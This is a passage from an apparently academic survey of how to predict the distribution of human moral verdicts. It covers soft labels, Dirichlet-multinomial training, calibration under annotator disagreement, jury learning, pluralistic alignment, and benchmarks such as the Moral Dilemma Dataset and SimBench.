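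Jiang and colleagues cite this criticism in the journal version of the Delphi work. They say they release the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements". They accept that crowdsourced judgments contain shared prejudices and propose correcting these with general principles of justice. They also point to evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have much in common.

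The first part of this reply is sound for a forecast worded as a forecast, so not every predictive model is prescriptive. But Delphi's verdicts are not worded as forecasts, and a statement in a paper does not change what a user reads. The appeal to common ground also does not help with split cases, because people lack common ground on them.

Talat and colleagues also warn that a norm built from conflicting judgments may contradict itself. Majority labels can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators judge the half-promise case and agree that voting for Fred is wrong only if Anna's words amounted to a promise and she was sober enough to be bound by it.

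| | Her words were a promise | She was sober enough | Voting for Fred is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority label | Yes | Yes | No |

A model trained on the bottom row would learn that Anna made a binding promise and is allowed to break it, but none of the three annotators believes both.

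In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) expected averaging to make Delphi's principles inconsistent in places, and tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires. They found some inconsistencies, but also a recognisable overall pattern. Delphi gave most weight to personal autonomy, as younger Americans tend to, and ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with none of the statements that harming someone can be acceptable for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups who labelled its data.

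### Minorities under averaging

A single verdict can also come from averaging people's preferences instead of taking the majority label. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The dataset contains about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. The system fits a preference vector, a list of weights for features of the outcome, to each person and averages these vectors. For a new dilemma, it chooses the option that scores highest on the averaged weights.

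One might expect this to give minorities a fair share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that it does not. They consider a population of two groups, each with identical preferences among its members. The minority makes up a share *α* of the population, and *φ* is the angle between the two groups' vectors. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on a fraction *φ*/180° of them. The averaged vector lies at an angle *ψ* from the majority's, where

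tan *ψ* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*),

and the minority gets its way in a fraction *ψ*/*φ* of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Disputed cases that go the minority's way |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority loses influence as its views move further from the majority's, which is when it has the most at stake. Averaging still treats it better than majority labels would, because in this setup a majority label would go against the minority in every disputed case.

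Feffer and colleagues also consider people who misreport their preferences to pull the average their way. The majority can always choose a report that makes the average match its true preferences, and in any equilibrium the majority wins every dispute. Misreporting is a concern if people know that their answers will control a car, but less so in a survey about promises, where respondents have little to gain by exaggerating.

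There is some evidence of a similar effect in real data, where populations are not made up of two uniform groups. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested several voting rules on Moral Machine preferences. It used options chosen for high disagreement because randomly drawn ones produced very similar preferences across countries. A single combined model performed much like a rule that picks the option with the most approvals, which suggests that the model is biased towards majority and plurality opinions.

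Feffer and colleagues discuss picking a person at random and following that person's preferences, which gives the minority influence in proportion to its size. A moral verdict predictor could do the same by returning the verdict of a randomly drawn member of the population. On a 55–45 case, its expected accuracy against another random person would be 50.5%, down from 55% if it always returned the majority verdict. The larger drawback is that two users could ask the same question and get opposite verdicts, and neither would learn from the answer that people are divided.

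## A distribution over human verdicts

A predictor that outputs "55% of people would call this wrong" preserves the size of the majority, which a majority label discards. Building one requires only a small change to the training target if the developers have kept the individual votes.

### Training on every vote

Suppose that 100 people judge a case and 55 of them call the act wrong. With a majority label, the training target is "wrong" with probability 1. With a soft label, the target is the vote itself, 0.55 for "wrong" and 0.45 for "not wrong". The loss on one case is

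*H*(*p*, *q*) = −∑ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of votes for answer *k* and *q*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to it. This is the same cross-entropy as before, and a majority label is the special case in which one answer has a share of 1.

Developers can train toward the same target without putting vote shares into the loss. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) describes a method that draws one vote at random for each case at the start of every pass through the data and trains on it as if it were the only answer. The expected loss is the same, because a vote for "wrong" is drawn 55% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested both methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, where about 50 people sorted each one into one of ten categories. With all the votes available, the two methods did equally well. With five votes per photograph,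 drawing single votes did slightly better (an average loss of 0.560 against 0.586), but with only five training runs per method.

### Why the true share scores best

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the share they actually believe. If a share *p* of people call an act wrong and the forecast is *q*, the expected loss on one randomly drawn vote is

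−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

Its slope is zero only where *q* equals *p*, and every other forecast gives a higher loss. Here are some values for a true share of 55%, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Forecast for "wrong" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 55% | 0.688 |
| 70% | 0.738 |
| 90% | 1.094 |
| 99% | 2.078 |

The last four forecasts would score the same on accuracy because they all name the majority answer. Under cross-entropy, a forecast of 99% has three times the loss of a forecast that matches the true share, because the 45% of people who disagree each add a large penalty.

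Even the perfect forecast has a loss of 0.688, because nobody can predict how a randomly drawn person will vote. The rest of the loss, 1.39 for the forecast of 99%, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far a forecast is from people's votes, which is zero only for a perfect match. The table also shows a weakness of this measure for split cases. The loss for a forecast of 50% is only 0.005 higher than for the correct 55%, so a model that returned 50% for every closely divided case would score almost perfectly on them.

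*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and recognising what a blurry picture shows. Soft labels lowered the KL divergence by 13% on the sentences, 16% on politeness and 32% on the pictures. (The abstract gives 32% as the average, but these figures average 20%.) Accuracy against the majority label did not fall, and on the sentences it rose from 51.8% to 55.3%. None of the tasks involves a moral verdict, though judging politeness is close to one.

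Collecting many votes is expensive. One alternative is label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from each majority label and spreads it over all the answers. Kohli tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), using sentence pairs with 100 votes each and measuring how closely a model's uncertainty about a pair tracked disagreement among annotators. The correlation was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. Smoothing softens every label by the same amount, so the model can't learn from it which items divide people.

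Kohli also repeated the training with fewer votes per item. About ten were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ between tasks. If moral verdicts behave at all similarly, the median of eight votes in *SCRUPLES* is nearly enough to match the distribution of votes decently on average, but too few to tell split cases from clear ones.

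### Two meanings of 50%

Suppose a predictor outputs 50% for the assisted death case. Its training data may have contained many similar cases that divided people evenly, or it may have contained nothing similar, in which case the people whose verdicts it predicts might be nearly unanimous. A user would want to know which, because in the second situation the 50% is no evidence that anyone disagrees.

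Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that some researchers read a model's output probabilities as its confidence that its answer is correct, while others read them as the spread of human answers. Baan and colleagues recommend using these probabilities for the spread of human answers and adding a separate mechanism for the model's own uncertainty.

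Training on one vote per case can't distinguish disagreement among people from the predictor's own uncertainty, however many cases there are. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains this with X-rays that may or may not show a bone in need of a cast, and the argument carries over to moral verdicts. Suppose a predictor gives a 50% chance of a "wrong" verdict in each of 1,000 cases. In one scenario, people are evenly divided on every case. In another, they unanimously condemn half of the acts and unanimously accept the other half, but the predictor can't tell which half a case belongs to. With one vote per case, both scenarios yield about 500 votes for "wrong".

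A second vote on each case settles the matter. If people are evenly divided on every case, the two voters will disagree about half the time. If people are unanimous on every case, two voters will never disagree. More generally, if the true shares *p* in a group of cases average *q*, two voters on the same case disagree with probability

2*q*(1 − *q*) − 2 Var(*p*).

If the forecast is 50% and only 30% of pairs disagree, the variance of the true shares is 0.10, and a typical case lies about 32 percentage points from an even split. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that when uncertainty is measured by squared errors, two votes per case are enough to approximate how much of it comes from division among people and how much from the model. They note that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, occur only once. For moral verdicts, though, a pollster can always ask another person.

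### The Dirichlet-multinomial layer

Lourie and colleagues built a remedy into the model they trained on *SCRUPLES*. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which takes a raw score *z*ₖ for each answer, computes its exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get a probability. Lourie and colleagues keep the exponentials and skip the division:

*α*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ).

These positive numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of vote shares is. They work rather like imaginary votes. Their proportions give the expected shares, *α*ₖ / *A*, where *A* is the sum of all the *α*ₖ. These are the same probabilities that softmax would have produced, but softmax discards *A*. The larger *A* is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around the expected shares.

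Training then uses the vote counts directly. If *N* people vote and *Y*ₖ of them choose answer *k*, the probability of that result is

P(*Y* | *α*) = [Γ(*N* + 1) Γ(*A*) / Γ(*N* + *A*)] × ∏ [Γ(*Y*ₖ + *α*ₖ) / (Γ(*Y*ₖ + 1) Γ(*α*ₖ))],

and the loss is its negative logarithm. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, so Γ(*N* + 1) is *N* factorial. (The formula printed in *SCRUPLES* has Γ(*N*) and Γ(*Y*ₖ) in those places, which makes it undefined when an answer gets no votes. The terms do not depend on the model's output, so leaving them out altogether would not change the training.)

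Two outputs with the same expected share can now have quite different consequences.

| | Dirichlet(1, 1) | Dirichlet(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share for "wrong" | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the share | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Probability that ten of ten people say "wrong" | 9.1% | 0.15% |
| Probability of a 5–5 vote | 9.1% | 23% |
| Expected share after ten of ten say "wrong" | 92% | 55% |

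Dirichlet(1, 1) treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, so it is the right output when the model has no information about what people think. Dirichlet(50, 50) means that people are close to evenly divided, with a share between 40% and 60%. The last row adds the observed votes to the parameters and shows how far a small poll should move each forecast. Parameters below 1 cover the case where people are unanimous but the model has no information about which verdict they share. Dirichlet(0.1, 0.1) also has a mean of 50%, but it assigns a 38% probability to ten out of ten people saying "wrong".

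Training with this layer penalises predictions of a split that the votes don't support. If a vote comes out 10–0, the loss is 6.5 nats for Dirichlet(50, 50) and 2.4 for Dirichlet(1, 1). But this works only if cases have several votes. With a single vote, the formula above reduces to *α*ₖ / *A*, the ordinary softmax probability, and the size of *A* doesn't affect the loss, which is the X-ray problem again.

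### Results on SCRUPLES

Lourie and colleagues tested the layer on their anecdotes and on a simpler set of 10,000 pairs of actions, where crowdworkers picked the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to quieten a toddler in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so the scores below are of historical interest.

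| | Anecdotes (five answers) | Paired actions (two answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa, trained on majority labels | 1.046 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa with the Dirichlet layer | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated optimum | 0.742 | 0.498 |

All figures are cross-entropy on test cases, so lower is better. On the anecdotes, the Dirichlet layer closed about 5% of the gap between RoBERTa and the optimum. Equal probabilities are also a very weak baseline. A forecaster who ignored the text and always predicted the forum's overall shares (54.4% for "the other person is in the wrong", and so on) would score about 1.13, weighting every judgment equally rather than every anecdote. RoBERTa learned only a little from the stories. Lourie and colleagues suspect that it had more trouble following long narratives than learning basic moral judgments, since it came closer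 to the optimum on the short pairs.

Readers need the estimated optimum to tell whether 1.030 is good. Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows exactly what share of the community would give each answer but not who will happen to vote. Its loss is the lowest that any forecaster could expect. Nobody can observe the true shares, so they estimate this loss and call the result BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus).

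1. They assume that the true shares vary from case to case according to a Dirichlet distribution, and they fit its parameters to the vote counts.
2. For each case, they add its votes to the fitted parameters, which gives the range of shares that remain plausible. If the parameters were (1, 1), a vote of 8–0 would lead to Dirichlet(9, 1), with a mean of 90% rather than 100%.
3. They compute the loss that the oracle would have on the actual votes, averaged over this range of shares and then over all cases.

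In simulations modeled on the anecdotes, the estimate for cross-entropy was within 0.1% of the oracle's real score. With only three votes per case, the error was about 1%. The simulations drew votes independently, but forum members can read one another's replies before posting. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the original post, which reduces the risk of imitation but doesn't rule it out. If people follow the first few replies, votes will look more one-sided than the community is, and the estimated optimum will be lower than any predictor could reach from the text.

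The scores improved because of training on all the votes, not because of the Dirichlet layer. In a controlled comparison on development data, RoBERTa's score on the anecdotes improved from 1.043 with majority labels to 1.027 with either soft labels or the Dirichlet layer. On the paired actions, it improved from 0.578 to 0.570 with either method. Treating each judgment as a separate training example did not help on the anecdotes (1.045), probably because a few posts with thousands of votes dominated the training.

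The reason to use the layer is therefore the extra number *A*, which these scores do not test. Cross-entropy uses one probability per answer, so it evaluates the expected shares but does not measure how tightly the distribution clusters around them. A suitable test would compare the observed rate of disagreement between pairs of voters with the rate the model predicts.

### Calibration when people disagree

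Researchers commonly check a model's probabilities for calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is correct 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases by the probability of the top answer and averages the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups.

Researchers usually count an answer as correct if it matches the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this penalises predictors that report the true split. Suppose 55% of people say "wrong" in each of 100 cases. A perfect predictor outputs 55% for "wrong" every time. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% and its calibration error is 45 percentage points. The error would fall to zero only if the predictor output 100% every time, which would falsely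 imply that everyone agrees.

The same problem appears in real data. Baan, Aziz and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs chosen because earlier annotators had been divided on them, with 100 new votes on each. An oracle that output the exact vote shares got an ECE of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

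Correcting a model against majority labels can make its forecasts worse. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with artificial data in which annotators agree on two groups of items and split 70–30 on a third. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it raised the error against the labels of randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it pushed the model towards certainty on the divided group.

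The fix is to choose the temperature scaling constant using the votes themselves. On ChaosNLI, this reduced RoBERTa's error against randomly drawn annotators to 3.2%, compared with 10.6% when Tao and colleagues used majority labels. One randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as all 100, because temperature scaling estimates a single number from more than a thousand items, so the noise in individual votes averages out. This is compatible with Kohli's finding that a model needs many votes per item, since learning the right share for each case is much harder.

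### The 2025 shared task

Researchers have run three competitions on predicting disagreement, called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases, and whether one statement follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of answers, the answers of individual annotators, or both. None of the datasets was about moral verdicts, but the methods would apply to them.

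The three best teams overall did both by predicting each annotator's answers separately and adding up the results. The winning team, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then on the competition data. It then prompted the model with as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit. Information about annotators' age, gender and other demographic details made little difference to its results. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed team's method, which also gave a language model examples of each annotator's answers.

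This approach requires earlier answers from the annotators. Everyone whose answers the teams had to predict in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A moral verdict predictor that forecasts the opinion of US adults must work without earlier answers from nearly all of them.

Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it because one of them, Rizzi, had found with colleagues in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. For irony they used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute gaps between predicted and observed shares. For answers on a numerical scale they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are, so if everybody picks 6 on a six-point scale, a forecast of 5 scores better than a forecast of 1. Moral ratings often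 use such scales, and cross-entropy ignores their order.

Manhattan distance is easy to interpret, but it is not a proper scoring rule when the true shares are estimated from a few votes. Suppose that 90% of people would call an act wrong and we score forecasts against five random votes. All five will say "wrong" 59% of the time. The true forecast of 90% then has an expected distance of 0.24, while a forecast of 100% has 0.20, so a forecaster scores better by overstating the agreement. Baan, Aziz and colleagues describe their measure, half the Manhattan distance, as a proper scoring rule, which is correct if the exact shares are known. With cross-entropy or the Brier score, which squares the gaps, forecasting the true share gives the best expected score even with few votes.

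The irony dataset had about five votes per item. The team PromotionGo, which tied with Opt-ICL for first place on it, trained its model to minimise the Manhattan distance directly, which steers a model towards the median of the possible vote shares instead of the mean. Opt-ICL's distance was 0.422, so its forecasts were off by 21 percentage points on average. Always predicting the most common distribution was off by 26 points. These figures are hard to judge without something like BEST for comparison. On an item that divides people evenly, even a perfect forecast would be off by 19 points on average, because five votes cannot split evenly and often split 4–1 or 5–0.

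### What vote shares leave out

Even a predictor that overcame all these difficulties would return the same narrow distribution around 50% for all three running cases. More votes would narrow it further but would not show why judgment is split.

Statistical analysis of the votes does not get around this, because its explanation depends on what the analyst assumes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses annotation errors under two assumptions. If each item has one correct label for everyone, ambiguous items are associated with more errors, as one would expect if the same things confuse people. If the standard is instead each annotator's own considered answer, ambiguous items are associated with fewer errors, and disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between annotators.

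Predicting individual responses, as the best LeWiDi teams did, can at least show who is on each side. If older respondents mostly condemn the daughter in the assisted death case and younger ones mostly do not, a developer could report separate distributions for the two groups. But the age gap could come from different principles, different readings of the question, or different guesses about how ill the father was. To distinguish these explanations, the developer would have to ask respondents about more than their verdicts and train the predictor on those answers too.

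## Pluralistic alignment and how well language models reproduce the split

The systems in the LeWiDi competition learned from human votes on their specific task. A general language model can answer moral questions without training on such votes, and many people now ask it to. But developers usually train these models to give replies that people rate highly, which favours one good answer over a range of answers. Researchers who want models to preserve human disagreement call their goal pluralistic alignment.

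### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three versions of this goal.

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of views the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

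A steerable model faithfully adopts the viewpoint a user asks for, such as that of a culture, an ethical theory or a particular value.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

Here is what each might return for the assisted death case.

| Aim | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Many people hold that she did wrong, because nobody should end a life even on request. Many others hold that she did not, because he was of sound mind and the choice was his." |
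| Steerable, asked to put the dying man's wishes first | "She did nothing wrong." |
| Distributional | "She did wrong" to half of the users who ask, and "She did nothing wrong" to the other half. |

The Overton reply presents the same verdicts as a verdict distribution, but with reasons instead of numbers. Omitting the numbers does little harm here because the two sides are equally large. If 95% of people were on one side, the same format would make the other 5% look like half of the population. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. The developer must also decide how many people need to hold a view for it to count as reasonable, and that threshold determines whether the reply includes a view held by 4% of people. The definition also counts a popular answer as reasonable even if there is no evidence for it.

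A steerable reply can be just as definite as a point prediction. A definite reply is fine if the requested viewpoint settles the case, as it does in the table, but misleading if the user asks for the view of nurses, who disagree with one another. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model steered towards a population may still need to present several answers, and that broad categories can encourage stereotyping.

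Some developers have built Overton models. One system, Modular Pluralism, queries several models trained on the views of different communities and uses another model to merge their replies. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives on its own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbots may already do some of this, since their longer replies often mention a few points of view.

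There is less research on whether such replies cover the views people actually hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works and found 29 that both pursued one of the three aims and measured success against real people. Only four of these concerned the Overton aim. All four used a whole population as their standard, and none checked whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

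### A lottery or a statement

A model can satisfy the distributional definition by picking each reply at random, with probability proportional to the share of people who support it. This is equivalent to returning the verdict of a randomly chosen person, and it also hides the disagreement from each user.

A single reply of "she did wrong" is weak evidence of whether people are evenly split or nine in ten condemn her, since its probability is 50% in the first case and 90% in the second. A user would have to ask about 100 times to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that their evaluation queries models repeatedly, although users often see a single reply.

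A model that states the shares gives every user the same information in one reply. Taken literally, the definition of a distributional model excludes such a model, because nobody in the poll answered "50% of people call this wrong". The definition fits simulations better. A psychologist who wants 1,000 simulated participants needs 1,000 individual answers and wants random variation among them. Sorensen and colleagues list simulation and survey piloting among the main uses of distributional models, but warn that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled.

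### Whose shares

Both formats require choosing a population to match. The choice is clear for a survey of US adults, but Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general chatbot with users worldwide should match, without answering the question.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person who deploys the model choose whose judgments its output reflects. They argue that a decision-maker usually needs to know who disagrees and why, not only how many people disagree. Their method has four steps.

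1. Train a model to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would label a new item.
2. Ask the user to compose a jury by allotting seats to people with certain characteristics, such as six women and six men.
3. Draw annotators who fit the seats, predict their votes, and repeat this with many juries of the same composition.
4. Take the average vote of each jury and report the median of these averages, along with a display of how the jurors voted.

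The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the result.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for deciding whether comments are toxic. Compared with the juries implicit in a large toxicity dataset, the moderators' juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation and non-binary people 31.5 times. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. Modelling annotators individually also reduced the average error in predicting a juror's rating to 0.62, from 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels.

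The choice of jury can decide the verdict on a split case. Suppose that 70% of religious people and 30% of non-religious people think the daughter did wrong. A jury of eight religious and four non-religious members will on average be 57% against her, and a jury with those numbers reversed will be 57% in her favour. Jury learning makes this choice visible, which is better than leaving it to whoever happened to label the data. It does not determine which jury is right, and Gordon and colleagues defend it as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". It is also limited to people in the dataset, so a jury cannot include hospice nurses if none of them labelled the data.

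Sorensen and colleagues extend the idea to longer replies. Each of *n* jurors gives a reply a score *j*ᵢ, and a welfare function combines the scores:

*w*_α = ((1/*n*) ∑ *j*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors receive. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. At α = 1 the geometric mean replaces the formula, and as α grows without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose an evenly split jury judges replies about the assisted death. Each juror gives 9 points to a reply with their own verdict, 1 to a reply with the opposite verdict, and 4 to a reply that sets out both views.

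| Reply | α = 0 | α = 1 | α without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Both views | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Taking either side maximises the jurors' average rating, but presenting both views is better if the least satisfied jurors get more weight. The calculation assumes that a 9 from one juror means the same as a 9 from another, which Sorensen and colleagues admit may be false.

A model can also predict the overall split correctly while making large errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups, where one favours an answer by 80% to 20% and the other opposes it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups is 60 points off for each but still gets the overall 50% right. For the assisted death, it could predict that religious people mostly approve and non-religious people mostly condemn, and a test against the whole poll would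 not detect the error.

A user also cannot select a population simply by writing in its language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on moral questions in six languages. On one dataset, where speakers of each language had supplied the correct answers for that language, the models scored 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi on weighted F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The paper used majority labels, so it did not test whether the models could predict vote shares, but a model that often misses a population's majority verdict is unlikely to get its vote shares right.

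### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues measured how well language models reproduce the spread of human moral verdicts. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas come from the Reddit forum that also supplied *SCRUPLES*. The researchers kept only verdicts that the poster was or was not in the wrong, which excludes answers that fit neither option.

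Models may have seen forum posts in training, so the team used only posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in neutral language. They asked the same model three times whether each rewritten post came from the forum and discarded every post it recognised at least once, which left only 7.2% of the posts.

For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model whether the behaviour was acceptable, once for each human judgment. They measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model replies that said "acceptable". Across all dilemmas, the gap averaged about 25 percentage points for the best single models. A panel that mixed replies from all ten models did slightly better, at 22 points. Giving the models an invented age and gender did not help.

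These averages should be compared with simple baselines. In an evenly split case, a predictor that always outputs a single verdict has a gap of 0.5, and one that always outputs 50% has a gap of zero. The dilemmas are spread almost equally across five levels of consensus, from majorities of 50–60% to 90–100%. If shares are spread evenly within each level, the baselines have the following average gaps.

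| Predictor | All dilemmas | Near an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Best single models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Panel of ten models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |
| Always says 50% | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |
| Always names the majority verdict | about 0.25 | about 0.45 |

So the best single models did about as well overall as a predictor that always outputs 50%. OpenAI's o1 did a little better than the others, at 0.23. The panel was only slightly ahead. On the most divided dilemmas, both the single models and the panel were far worse than the constant 50%. Even the leading models often gave the same verdict every time on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

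The ten models were GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, DBRX and Qwen 1.5-72B. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have overtaken them all, so the figures describe that generation. The prompt told the models to act as impartial moral evaluators, so they gave their own verdicts instead of forecasting what people would say. A model that always gives the same verdict might still be able to predict that people are divided.

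### Value profiles

To close the gap, Russo and colleagues looked at the reasons people and models gave and sorted the values mentioned into 60 categories, such as honesty, autonomy and care. The ten values models used most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with only 35.2% for people's top ten. The researchers reasoned that if models drew on a wider range of values, they might also give a wider range of verdicts.

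Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the values in the prompt.

1. Count how often people mention each value across the whole dataset.
2. Estimate a separate distribution of values for each topic, such as family or work, starting from the overall counts.
3. For every reply needed, draw a few values with weights from the topic's distribution. One profile might stress honesty, the next loyalty.
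4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask for a verdict that follows it.

The average gap fell from 22 points for the panel to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as an improvement of 64.3%. On dilemmas where people were split almost evenly, it fell from 31 points to 5. Always answering 50% would do equally well on those dilemmas, but it would be off by about 25 points over all dilemmas. The method improves on that by agreeing with people on clear dilemmas as well as spreading its verdicts on divided ones.

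There are two reasons for caution about the size of the improvement. First, the value counts came from human explanations in the same dataset, including those for the test dilemmas, and a developer would need similar explanations for any new kind of case. Second, the 5-point gap is surprisingly small. With 32 random replies, even a model set to exactly the right probability would miss an even split by seven points on average, so a 5-point gap is hard to explain unless the divided dilemmas had about twice the usual number of judgments.

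The method is an elaborate form of steering that mixes viewpoints to reproduce the share of the population that holds each verdict. Each reply still gives only one verdict, so a user would learn the shares only if the system tallied many replies and reported the totals.

### SimBench and the cost of standard alignment

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* covers one forum. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, economic choices and the Moral Machine. Given a description of a group of people, the models had to reproduce the distribution of the group's answers.

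The score compares a model's distribution *Q* with the human distribution *P* and with *U*, which gives every answer the same probability:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)).

TVD is the total variation distance, half the Manhattan distance. For a yes/no question, it is the gap between the two shares of "yes". If 80% of people say "yes", a forecast of 70% is off by 10 points and a forecast of 50% by 30, so the 70% forecast scores 67. The formula would divide by zero on an exact tie, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.

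The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning it closed about two-fifths of the distance between equal probabilities and the truth. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than equal probabilities. Applying the same formula to the averages from the Moral Dilemma Dataset gives roughly 12 for the panel and 68 for value profiles. The leading models were better at opinion surveys than at choices between actions, including those in the Moral Machine.

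Scores rose steadily with model size and with performance on a test of broad knowledge, so newer models may well score higher. But larger, more knowledgeable models may still have a problem that comes from training models to be helpful.

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and give replies that people prefer. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that this tuning makes the distribution of a model's answers less like the human one. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from US survey answers rose from 0.37 before tuning to 0.53 after it.

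Hu and colleagues found that the effect depends on how divided people are. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped questions by the entropy of people's answers, scaled from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even spread. Where people agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement increased (a correlation of −0.94) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more evenly divided questions, tuning made predictions worse. All three running cases are at the most evenly divided end of this range.

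Hu and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which each stage of training measures error. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people often write, so the base model learns to cover every common answer. Tuning rewards the model for concentrating on a reply that scores well, even if it neglects other good replies. In their statistical analysis, better instruction-following raised the average score by about 6.5 points, while the narrower spread of answers lowered it by 1.7.

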